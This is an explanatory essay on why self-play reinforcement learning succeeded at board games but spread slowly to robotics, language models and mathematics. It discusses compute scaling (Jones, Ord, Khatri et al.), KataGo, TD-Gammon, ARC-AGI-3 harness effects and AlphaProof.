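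On every board, play stays close to random at first, then improves steadily with more computation, and levels off when it is perfect. During the steady stretch, ten times as much computation adds about 500 Elo points, and a player with twice its opponent's computation wins about two games in three. Jones noticed that the odds are the same in a lottery where each player gets random draws in proportion to its computation and the highest number wins. Training might therefore work by collecting strategies more or less at random, though Jones says the match could be a coincidence.

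Harder problems quickly use up extra computation. Each step up in board size multiplies the computation needed for perfect play by seven, so a 9×9 board needs about 118,000 times as much as a 3×3 board. Jones's fastest network took about three hours on one graphics card to reach almost perfect play on the 9×9 board. The other rows below assume that the factor of seven continues to hold on boards larger than he tested.

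| Board | Training time on one card |
|---|---|
| 9×9 | 3 hours |
| 11×11 | 6 days |
| 13×13 | 300 days |
| 19×19 | About 97,000 years |

On this pattern, a laboratory that gets ten times as many chips can train a system to play perfectly only on a board about one size larger. However, AlphaZero succeeded at Go on a 19×19 board without playing perfectly, because it only had to play better than people.

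Jones also found that training and search can replace each other. A network with ten times as much training plays equally well with about a fifteenth of the search during a game. He had expected that improving play would take less computation through search than through training. He explains the result by noting that search has to improve only the current move, while training has to improve play in every position that might arise. Other researchers have since found a similar relation between computation and strength in Connect Four and Pentago (*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, 2024).

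These results are good evidence that computing power limits self-play when the simulator and score are exact and the algorithm already suits the game, as was the case in every run. Jang learned how much the algorithm matters when he tried to plan his Go program with scaling curves like Jones's. His curves looked plausible while his search still had bugs, and he later realised he had been measuring how performance scales on bad data.

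### One bit per attempt

Language models need much more computation for each lesson they learn from reinforcement learning. If a fraction *p* of attempts pass, then finding out whether one attempt passed provides on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. The maximum is one bit, when half of the attempts pass. When 1% pass, a success is surprising and provides 6.6 bits, but it happens only once in a hundred attempts, and each failure provides about 0.014 bits because the model was expected to fail. The average is 0.08 bits.

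The formula does not include the length of the attempt. A model receives a single pass or fail whether it answers in one sentence or works through a week-long project, but the project uses far more computation.

| Attempts that pass | Bits per attempt | Bits per million tokens, at 10,000 tokens an attempt | Bits per million tokens, at a million tokens an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 100 | 1 |
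| 10% | 0.47 | 47 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 8 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

Pretraining provides much more information. Dwarkesh's example is an untrained model that has to complete "The sky is" from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. In pretraining, the text shows that the next token is "blue", which provides about 16.6 bits if the model had assigned every token the same probability. In reinforcement learning, the same model would have to sample tokens at random and would need about 100,000 attempts on average to produce "blue" once. Jang added that many reinforcement learning problems stay in this early stage, where success is rare, almost the whole time and may never produce a success.

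Long attempts also make it harder to train for more steps. As a model learns to reason for longer, its answers may grow in proportion to the number of training steps. Ten times as many steps would then make the final answers ten times as long and require about 100 times as much computation in total.

### Ord's estimate and the replies to it

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information models get from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. He estimates that each token in pretraining provides at most 16 bits, and about 3 bits once the model can predict most text well. Reasoning models in 2025 often generated more than 10,000 tokens before the answer was marked right or wrong, which comes to less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a skilled person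 an hour or two, he guesses that a model generates about a million tokens, which lowers the rate to a millionth of a bit per token. He concludes that the change from pretraining to reinforcement learning cut the information available from each hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

Ord himself notes several weaknesses in this argument. His figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a model may learn less in either kind of training. Partial credit can provide more than one bit per attempt. Information also differs in value, since it is nearly always useful to know whether a program works but rarely useful to know the exact wording of a hasty internet comment.

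Go shows another limit of counting bits. Its rules fit on a page, and an unlimited computer could work out perfect play from them without receiving any more information. AlphaZero had to play millions of games because its computation was limited, but it gained a great deal of skill from very little outside information. A low rate of information therefore does not limit how much skill a system can acquire, though it does increase the computation needed to acquire it.

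Ord suspects that reinforcement learning produces narrower abilities than pretraining does. It made DeepMind's programs superhuman at single games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining, by contrast, taught models about thousands of subjects that nobody had chosen. If he is right, more reinforcement learning will bring large gains on the tasks developers train for but fewer unexpected gains on other tasks.

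A second essay, Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, used the measured performance of OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning brings the same gain as letting a model use 100 times as much computation when it answers. He thinks the early increases were practical only because developers started from very little. One published figure supports this. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3.75% as much computation for reinforcement learning on its R1-Zero model as for pretraining. Increasing that amount about 27-fold would have matched the computation used for pretraining, but a 10,000-fold increase would have required 375 times as much.

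The online version, *How well does RL scale*, estimates that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning. This figure rests partly on Jones, whom Ord cites for the claim that 100 times as much training is worth about 1,000 times as much computation in use. Jones's own ratio of 15 to 10 gives only 225. Ord then squares the factor, so 1,000 becomes a million, but 225 becomes about 51,000. Ord also cites the research group Epoch AI for the figure of 1,000, and Jones's ratio comes from a Hex program, which is a doubtful guide to language models. Even so, the final estimate changes about twentyfold with this one uncertain input.

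Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to the second essay, calls Ord's framing useful but objects that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. The second objection matters more here, because better methods could reach the same ability without a 10,000-fold increase, which is out of reach at today's prices and with today's methods.

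### Where the curves level off

More data on language models comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip) to compare training methods. Most of their runs trained a model with eight billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Every 100 steps, the team tested it on 1,000 problems it had not trained on. The pass rate R followed the curve

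R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is the computation used so far, R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, the model has made 91% of its gain at ten times C_mid and 99% at 100 times. The next tenfold increase can then add no more than the last 1%.

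The curve predicts well. In the longest run, the team fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely matched the model's performance over the next 50,000. Every such curve must eventually flatten because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%, but the team's best method levelled off at about 61%, and other methods levelled off at different levels.

| Change | Main effect |
|---|---|
| More exact arithmetic in the network's last layer | Raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in an early version |
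| A different formula for the training loss | Raised the ceiling by a large margin |
| Longer answers, up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| More problems in each training step | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| A much larger model | Much higher ceiling; beat the small model with a sixth of its reinforcement learning |
| Generating answers while training continues | Reached about the same ceiling sooner |

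A larger model, longer answers and larger training steps all use more computation, so a laboratory with more chips can raise a model's ceiling as well as approach it. The more exact arithmetic and the loss formula are instead improvements in method, but their effects overlap. When the team removed the more exact arithmetic from the finished method, the small model's ceiling hardly changed.

Khatri and colleagues see a version of the bitter lesson in their results, because some methods that did best with little computation fell behind with more. A laboratory with few chips can therefore unknowingly choose the wrong method. Their own recipe combines existing techniques, and its loss formula is a standard policy gradient with a limit on each token's weight. This is good evidence that the methods already existed. However, the study covers only problems that a program can check, and the model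 trained repeatedly on the same set of about 53,000 problems, so new problems might also change the performance ceiling.

### KataGo and the price of strong Go

The main objection to the computing-power view is that a better algorithm can greatly reduce the computing power needed. The clearest case is KataGo, which David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street built to make self-play more efficient. Wu (2019) reports in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the computation. Jang's figure of 40 is slightly lower than the paper's.

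| Program | Chips and time | Total |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, Go | 5,000 TPUs for several days | About 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 GPUs for 13 to 14 days | About 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo, 2019 | About 27 GPUs for 19 days | About 1.4 GPU-years |

TPUs are Google's own chips, so the first row is not directly comparable with the others. Its figure is also uncertain, because Wu's total equals three days on 5,000 chips, but the peer-reviewed AlphaZero paper reports 13 days, which would come to about 178 TPU-years if all the chips ran throughout.

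KataGo saves computing power partly by searching less on most moves. A deep search gives the policy better training data, while shallow searches let the program finish more games, each of which gives the value function one more result to learn from. KataGo at first searched 600 continuations on a random quarter of its moves and 100 on the rest, and trained only on the moves with the deeper search. That averages 225 per move, so with the same computing power it can play about 2.7 times as many games as a program that always searches 600, while getting two-thirds as many deeply searched moves.

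KataGo also saves computing power by learning more from each game. It predicts who will own each of the 361 points on the board at the end, as well as who will win. If it loses because it misjudged one corner, the error appears in its predictions for that corner, which is a more direct signal of the cause than the loss alone. This method applies only to games with territory, but Wu suggests more generally that when a result is made up of parts, predicting the parts helps a network learn.

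Wu also found that the network benefits from some Go-specific inputs, such as which stones can be captured by a common sequence of moves. AlphaZero succeeds without them, but Wu thinks they are still useful. This counts against a strong reading of the bitter lesson, because two years after AlphaGo Zero, human knowledge still reduced the computation needed.

The size of the saving depends on what one measures. In an earlier estimate on the Jane Street blog, Wu compared KataGo with Leela Zero, a volunteer project, and put the gain at up to a factor of five for reaching professional strength but almost 100 for some earlier parts of training. Debugging also helped. According to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, the 19-day run, with major bugs fixed, passed the previous week-long run in little more than three days on slightly less hardware. The savings may not carry over to other games. *Engineering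 Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a study of training on a small budget, notes that the best balance between finishing more games and searching more positions can differ between Go and chess.

KataGo's better algorithm made computation more productive, and its developers then used more of it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that the first version took 513 GPU-days to train and that later, stronger networks took more than 15,000, or about 29 times as much.

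### Jang's small budget

Jang's Go program is cheaper still. He received about $10,000 in computing credits, and spent about $4,000 on early experiments and $3,000 on the final training run. He wanted to know whether faster chips had made Wu's techniques unnecessary. He concluded that some are no longer needed, though he stresses that nobody has peer-reviewed his results. The type of network no longer seems to matter much, and neither does varying the depth of search. But starting on a 9×9 board still saves a lot of time, because the network learns to judge endings there and can carry that knowledge over to the full board.

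However, Jang's $3,000 did not pay for learning Go from scratch, because the program he put online trained against KataGo's networks, which had already taken thousands of GPU-days to train. When he spoke to Dwarkesh, he was still checking whether his method could work without them. On the page for his code, *AutoGo*, he writes that his best model "plays OK but has some bugs", because it misjudges which groups of stones will survive.

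Jang expects the first team to do something to need much more computation than those who follow. The first team is trying to make the thing work at all, and has no strong opponent to learn from. AlphaZero's makers, for example, couldn't train against KataGo. A later team's success with less computation is therefore weak evidence that the first team could have managed with less.

### A gap that either input can close

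Suppose a program's strength depends on the product k × C, where C is computation and k is the efficiency of the method. ELF OpenGo used 74 GPU-years, and we can set its efficiency at 1. KataGo reached about the same strength with 1.4 GPU-years, so its efficiency was about 50. A team with 1.4 GPU-years and ELF's method could reach that strength with either about 50 times as many chips or KataGo's improvements. Its shortage can't be attributed to one input more than the other, because strength depends on their product.

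More computing power can substitute for better algorithms, but it also helps researchers find them. Some of Wu's techniques revived ideas from Go programs older than AlphaZero, so a team in 2017 could have tried them. Finding out which ideas worked would still have taken computing power. Wu writes that many of his ideas needed at least part of a real self-play run to test, which was hard to arrange until Jane Street helped.

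Khatri and colleagues' curves show when more computing power can substitute for a better method. A method that lowers C_mid reaches the same ceiling sooner, as adding chips would, but longer training cannot raise the ceiling, A. According to the fitted curves, the version with a ceiling of 52% would never have reached 61%, however long it ran. If self-play failed outside games because of something like a high C_mid, more training time and money would have been enough, whereas if the ceiling was too low, researchers had to change the method, the model or the training problems.

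For language models, the strongest argument for computing power is indirect. Ord notes that OpenAI increased pretraining computation about a million-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. If Jang is right that reinforcement learning works on language models because of what they learned in pretraining, then computation did open up new domains, though pretraining also needed a vast supply of human writing.

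More computing power would help the ten robots learning to load plates much less. A thousand times as many chips would let them learn more from each try, but each try would still take a minute.

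## How the explanations can be told apart

All four explanations fit the fact that self-play succeeded in games and spread slowly elsewhere. They predict different results when one input improves and the others stay the same.

### What each explanation predicts

| Change | If the simulator is missing | If the score is missing | If the algorithms are limited | If computing power is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
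| A better simulator with old methods | Large gain in the real world | Little gain | Little gain | Little gain, or a loss if the new simulator runs slower |
| More computation in the same simulator | Simulated results improve but real ones stall | The score rises but independent judges see little improvement | Progress levels off below the goal | Steady gains |
| A new method on the same budget | Gains mostly in simulation | Gains mostly in the faulty score | Large gain | As much gain as the computation it saves would buy |
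| A better score | Little gain | Large gain | Little gain | Little gain |

Adding computation is the most informative of these tests, because the result should differ under each explanation. A laboratory can train a robot policy for ten times as long and track its simulated score, its success on a real robot and observers' opinion of its work. If all three keep rising, training lacked computing power. If only the simulated score rises, the simulator is probably wrong. If the robot does exactly what it practised but observers dislike the result, the score is probably measuring the wrong thing.

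A new method's success is harder to interpret, since the method may only reduce the computation needed, as KataGo's did. Running the old method for much longer can show whether more computing power would have had the same effect.

Changing only one factor is also hard. A more accurate simulator often runs more slowly, so the learner gets less practice on the same chips. If the simulator runs at a tenth of the speed, a disappointing result could mean either that more accurate physics doesn't help or that the learner had too little practice.

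### Why there may be no single cause

Suppose progress in some domain equals the smallest of three inputs, each measured from 0 to 1. If the simulator is at 0.2, computing power at 0.3 and the algorithm at 0.9, progress is 0.2. Perfecting the simulator raises progress only to 0.3, because computing power then becomes the limit.

| Inputs raised to 1 | Progress |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2 |
| Simulator | 0.3 |
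| Computing power | 0.2 |
| Algorithm | 0.2 |
| Simulator and computing power | 0.9 |
| Simulator and algorithm | 0.3 |
| Computing power and algorithm | 0.2 |
| All three | 1 |

A laboratory that buys chips first sees no change and may conclude that computing power is unimportant. But if it perfects the simulator first, the same chips raise progress from 0.3 to 0.9. The simulator accounts for 0.1 of the 0.7 total gain if it comes first and for all of it if it comes second, so the question of which input caused the progress has no clear answer.

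Progress doesn't always depend on the smallest input alone. If it were the product of the three numbers, it would start at 0.054, and perfecting any one of them would help. A perfect simulator would raise it to 0.27, perfect computing power to 0.18 and a perfect algorithm to 0.06. Researchers can therefore test how the inputs combine by improving each one a little in turn. If only one improvement helps, the inputs behave like the smallest-input example, and if all of them help, they behave more like a product.

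In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) applies a similar idea, which she calls the Anna Karenina principle, to the history of computing. Success requires many things to go right, and a shortage of any one is enough for failure. On this view, self-play's success at Go shows that every necessary input was good enough there, while a failure elsewhere shows only that at least one was not.

### Backgammon and Go

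Board games are a useful first test, because their rules have always supplied a perfect simulator and a perfect score. If self-play had needed nothing else, it should have spread quickly from one board game to the next. But Tesauro's TD-Gammon reached expert level at backgammon in the early 1990s, and no program beat a top Go professional until AlphaGo in 2016. The lack of a perfect simulator may explain why robots lagged behind games, but it can't explain why Go lagged behind backgammon by more than twenty years. It also can't explain the failures at Nim, where the rules supply a perfect simulator too.

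Pollack and Blair noticed the delay as early as 1996, writing in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?* that the program had not led to similar breakthroughs in other applications "or even other games". They suspected that backgammon itself was unusually easy to learn by self-play.

TD-Gammon used temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the estimate for one position towards the estimate for the position that follows. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) tested how much this method mattered by replacing it with a much cruder one called hill-climbing. Their first champion was a network whose 3,980 weights were all zero. In each round, the program made a challenger by adding random noise to the champion's weights, and the two played a few games. If the challenger won at least three out of four, the program moved the champion's weights 5% of the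 way towards the challenger's, without working out which moves had been good.

After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on the preferences of human experts. The best player that Pollack and Blair produced won about 45%. They thought several features of backgammon had made this possible:

- The dice take the players into many different positions, so they can't keep repeating the same narrow kind of game.
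- Games can't end in a draw. In chess or tic-tac-toe, two copies can settle into safe draws and stop improving.
- Even players who move at random eventually finish a game, so there is always a result to learn from.
- A player who is behind can often recover.

They measured the last of these by replaying positions with 200 sequences of dice rolls. While the two sides' pieces could still block or hit each other, a player's chance of winning usually stayed between about 15% and 85%, so almost every move could still affect the result. In many other tasks, an early blunder makes success practically impossible, and the learner learns nothing from the moves that follow.

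Pollack and Blair also tested whether self-play helped the program. They trained some networks against a fixed opponent taken from an earlier stage of the original run. Networks facing a weak opponent learned fast at first, then slowed as they began to win easily. Those facing a strong one learned very slowly at first because they hardly ever won. A network trained in the same way against its own champion did better than all the others. This is unusually direct evidence that an evenly matched opponent helps learning, since only the opponent changed.

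### Tesauro's reply

Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, agreed that it was surprising hill-climbing worked at all, but rejected the claim that it had roughly matched his own early results. His 1992 network, which had nearly the same design, won almost 56% of 10,000 games against Pubeval, compared with 40–45% for the hill-climbing network. He estimated that this gap corresponds to 400 to 550 points in the rating system used in human tournaments, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one.

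Tesauro suspected that hill-climbing had found only a linear strategy, which gives each feature of the board a fixed value and adds the values up. Such a strategy can't account for a piece being safe in one arrangement and in danger in another. Pubeval itself uses linear formulas, so a network that had learned more complicated patterns should have been able to beat it. When he repeated the experiment, his best player won 41% of its games against Pubeval, and its network's weights had stayed so small that the network was in effect a linear formula. He concluded that strong claims about why TD-Gammon worked were "unwarranted".

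Together the two papers come close to comparing two methods given the same amount of training. The game and the networks were almost the same, and hill-climbing had at least as much practice. Its 100,000 rounds took at least two games each, or at least 200,000 in total, whereas Pollack and Blair report about 100,000 training games for Tesauro's network of that size. The better algorithm clearly mattered more than Pollack and Blair allowed. Still, random changes to nearly 4,000 numbers produced a respectable player, which supports their view that backgammon is a forgiving game.

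Neither paper fully explains TD-Gammon's later strength. After 1992, Tesauro added features designed by experts, such as the chance that an exposed piece would be hit, and had the program search several moves ahead. The strength of the version that reached the level of the best human players therefore came partly from human knowledge and search, as well as from self-play.

The delay in Go had at least two causes, one in methods and one in hardware. Plaat writes that Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, made Go programs much stronger, but they then stayed around strong amateur level for years. Most researchers thought neural networks were too slow and inaccurate for games, and many master's theses seemed to confirm this. In 2013, graphics chips made it practical for a simple network to learn Atari games from screen pixels. AlphaGo combined this kind of learning with tree search, which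 had not been enough on its own.

### How much progress came from software

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, tried to separate the contributions of software and hardware to progress three years before AlphaGo's victory. Her basic method was to subtract from a field's total progress the part that faster computers alone would have produced.

| Field | Progress | Part due to hardware |
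|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 50 Elo points a year for four decades | Perhaps half, but the estimates are very noisy |
| Go | About one handicap stone a year for three decades | Around half |
| Physics simulations | Large gains in several areas | Roughly half |
| Factoring large numbers | 5.5 more digits a year for two decades | Unclear |
| Mixed integer programming, a type of optimisation problem | Some programs doubled in speed each year | None, since the comparison used the same hardware |

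In most of these fields, better algorithms produced gains 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware, which is between a third and a half of the total.

A jump in chess ratings at the end of 2008 shows why the effects of faster computers and better programs are hard to separate. The best rating on one widely used list rose sharply just as the organisers moved to faster computers and a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Either change could have explained the whole rise in that rating. But two other lists showed a smaller jump without a change of computer, and the average program on the first list gained about 120 points when the hardware changed. Grace therefore inferred that both had contributed.

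Subtraction only works if faster hardware would have helped the old program about as much as it helped the new one. In the smallest-input example, the effect of extra chips ranges from nothing to 0.7 depending on what else has changed, so no single figure for hardware would be right. Grace's estimates also concern game programs in general, most of which did not learn by self-play. They are good evidence that both software and hardware mattered, but they don't show how much either contributed to AlphaGo.

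### What else differed between the cases

Comparisons between games can also mislead because the games may differ in other ways that affect the results. Selection can introduce such differences, since people remember the games in which a method worked. If researchers tried self-play on twenty games and published only the three successes, those three would probably have something in common that made them easy. Grace warns of the same problem in her own data, because fields with fast progress are more likely to be reported on, and because qualities that are easy to measure may improve faster than others.

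Money and effort also differed. Most of the leading Go programs Grace lists in 2013 came from one or two people or from a university group. AlphaGo had a company's staff and computers, so its new method came with more hardware and more people. According to Hooker, specialised machines were rarely worth building in the decades when ordinary chips improved quickly, but companies paid for chess machines because beating a human champion brought prestige.

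Human data is another confounder. AlphaGo first learned from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero later learned without them, but its developers already knew that a similar design could work. Human data is an even larger part of the explanation for systems that start from a pretrained language model.

Finally, the available hardware affects which methods researchers can choose from. Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits existing hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the late 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to the calculations. The networks became practical only after people began using graphics chips designed for video games and films. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise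 cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Algorithms are harder to compare fairly when the hardware suits some better than others. If two methods have the same budget but the chips suit only one, the other may look like a bad idea when it is only slow on that hardware. A researcher in 1995 could have concluded from honest experiments that neural networks would never play Go well. Hooker notes that it is difficult to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

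### ARC-AGI-3 and games without practice

The explanations would be easier to tell apart with a test that researchers had not chosen to suit self-play and that a program could not practise beforehand. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an attempt at something like this, a set of puzzle games made by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. Each game has several levels, played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player receives no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The foundation published 25 games as examples and kept 110 others hidden, which it deliberately made harder and unlike the published ones. Ten people tried each game, and at least two of them solved it completely the first time they played it.

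The score for a level depends on how many actions the player needs:

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where *h* is the number of actions a good human player needed and *a* is the number the AI system needed. If the person needed 10 and the system needs 100, it scores 1%. The test also stops a system that uses more than five times the typical human number of actions. A program that had to learn each game from scratch, as AlphaZero does, would run out of actions almost before it had begun.

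When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That test used ARC Prize's Standard harness (the software that connects a model to the game), which lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write. With a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features, Astra scored 99.9%, and in one such run it took fewer actions than the typical human tester on 96% of levels.

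These results show that a system can play an unfamiliar game well without thousands of practice rounds. Astra's notes listed the objects, their positions, the rules it had found and the moves it planned, so it was building a small world model as it played. This was possible partly because the games are simple, with fixed goals and actions that always have the same result in the same situation. Learning how physical objects behave, such as how a wet plate slips from a robot's fingers, takes a different kind of evidence.

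The scores do not reveal why performance improved so much in six months. Opus 4.6 and Astra come from different companies and differ in many ways at once. A more controlled comparison appears in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same public games. The foundation's harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the record became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only about a sixth as much text. OpenAI was defending its own model, but the foundation later found a similar effect when it tested Astra:

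| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | OpenAI's memory features | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the Standard harness, scores rose with reasoning effort from the low setting upwards. With better memory, effort made almost no difference because every setting scored near the maximum. The better scores also cost less, so a shortage of computing power is a poor explanation for this gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the popular comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% used different harnesses. A reader could easily have credited the new model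 with an improvement that came partly from memory.

Part of the original difficulty may have been visual. *DiG-bench* (2026) reports an experiment with text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took a median of 24 steps and people took 23, although the model had scored only 0.40% on the hidden games in March. But the text versions could not copy the spatial puzzles exactly, and the hidden games are harder than the public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* also gives evidence that the visual format was not a complete obstacle. With a harness made by outside researchers, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, though it stayed at 0% on another.

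Undisclosed training is the most serious confounder. ARC Prize says models can't memorise the hidden games, but a developer could train a model on millions of similar ones. The foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, on purpose or by accident. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on those puzzles, the model used the correct colour for each number, although the instructions had not mentioned the colours.

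A model can invent practice puzzles and train on the solutions that pass an automatic check, which would be a form of self-play. If a developer prepared a model for ARC-AGI-3 this way, a high score would be evidence that practice on invented games transfers to new ones, but only weak evidence of how well the model could do without such practice.

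## The evidence from mathematics and programming

Mathematics and programming offer much of what board games offer, including automatic checks of a program's work. Mathematicians can write a statement and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a proof checker accepts or rejects every step. Programmers have compilers, which reject malformed code, and tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. Proof checkers and compilers are decades old, return results quickly and cause no physical wear. A program could have practised with them in the 1990s, but self-improvement in these fields began to advance rapidly only in the 2020s.

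Formal mathematics had an exact simulator and an exact score throughout this delay, so some other change must explain why progress came when it did.

### AlphaProof step by step

Google DeepMind built AlphaProof to prove statements in Lean. Together with a geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school pupils. *Nature* published the method on 12 November 2025 (Nature Asia, 2025).

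Lean shows the prover one or more goals. The prover applies tactics, which are commands that simplify a goal or break it into smaller ones. For example, to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n, a prover might split the goal into one case for even n and another for odd n. The proof is finished when no goals remain.

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof as a pretrained language model combined with AlphaZero's learning algorithm.

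1. A version of Google's Gemini model, adapted for the purpose, translates about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean.
2. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove each statement. A network suggests tactics, and a tree search looks ahead through their consequences.
3. Whenever Lean accepts a proof, training makes the network more likely to choose the tactics in it. The improved network can then solve harder problems, whose proofs become the next training data.
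4. If a problem resists, AlphaProof generates variants of it and trains on those it can prove, until it solves the original.

The search resembles AlphaZero's, even though proving a theorem involves no opponent. A chess player needs only one good move, but it has to work against every reply. Similarly, a proof needs only one good tactic for each goal, but if the tactic splits the goal in two, the program has to prove both parts. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that the search tree has special nodes for these splits, where the program chooses which part to attempt first.

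Translation mistakes do less damage in training than they would in an exam. If a translation leaves out a condition and makes a true statement false, AlphaProof can disprove it and Lean can check the disproof, so the altered problem is still useful practice.

The fourth stage is the closest to self-play, because the program sets its own tasks. If an equation in the original problem has to hold for all whole numbers, a variant might require it to hold only for even ones. The variant's proof may use a trick that the original problem also needs, and after training on that proof, the program tries the trick earlier in its search.

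### What AlphaProof achieved and what it cost

AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the contest's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. The geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won.

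The systems worked under easier conditions than the contestants in some ways. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems took up to three days on some problems. People translated the problems into Lean by hand. Four of the six problems also required finding an answer, such as all the functions with a certain property, before proving it correct. According to the *Nature* paper, as quoted by a participant in Wieser's forum thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), the general-purpose model Gemini 1.5 Pro, with access to Python, generated hundreds of candidate answers, and the right one was among them every time.

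*NanoProof* (2026), which presents a cheaper open prover, gives AlphaProof's reported computing costs in days of work by one of Google's TPU chips.

| Stage | TPU-days |
|---|---|
| Translating problems into Lean | 100,000 |
| Main training | 80,000 |
| Extra training on variants, per problem | 500 |

The first two rows add up to about 493 TPU-years, roughly 3 to 12 times the estimates for AlphaZero's Go run, although the chips may not be comparable. More than half of that computing time went into preparing problems. AlphaZero needed no such preparation because every game of Go starts from the same empty board.

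### What had been missing

Google DeepMind says the scarcity of human-written formal proofs had held back machine learning in formal languages. Pretraining helped AlphaProof get around this shortage. A model trained on a great deal of ordinary mathematics could translate problems into Lean, and a pretrained network could suggest sensible tactics from the start.

Suppose a proof needs 20 steps, with only one right choice at each. If a program picks the right one with probability *q*, it completes the proof with probability q²⁰.

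| Chance of the right step | Average attempts per finished proof |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10⁴⁰ |
| 50% | About 1 million |
| 80% | 87 |
| 90% | 8 |

A program that starts in the first row will never succeed, however reliable the proof checker is. One that starts in the third row first succeeds within minutes or hours, and every success makes the next more likely. Real proofs are easier than this, since many have several routes and a search can go back and try another step. But the table shows why self-improvement might start suddenly after decades without any, once the first policy is good enough.

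This doesn't fit neatly into any of the four explanations. AlphaProof's search and training loop were close to AlphaZero's, so those methods already existed. Pretraining needed a suitable type of network, a lot of computing power and a vast amount of human writing. A team in 2018 with unlimited chips but no pretraining would have had no obvious way to get from the first row to the third. The four explanations leave out human data, which seems to have been at least as important here as any of them.

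### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Most developers don't use Lean or tree search. They reinforce a pretrained model's attempts when the final answer matches the known answer or, in programming, when the code passes its tests.

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, is the best-known public example, because DeepSeek published its method. In an experiment called R1-Zero, DeepSeek rewarded its pretrained model only for correct answers in the required format, without first showing it worked solutions. The model's success rate on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, rose from about 16% to more than 70%. The model also began to write much longer answers in which it checked and revised its work.

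The model attempts each problem several times, and an attempt's effect on training depends on how it compares with the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 out of 16 attempts are right, and right attempts earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt a value of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

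| Chance that one attempt is right | Groups of 16 with both right and wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | Nearly all |
| 90% | 81% |
| 99% | 15% |

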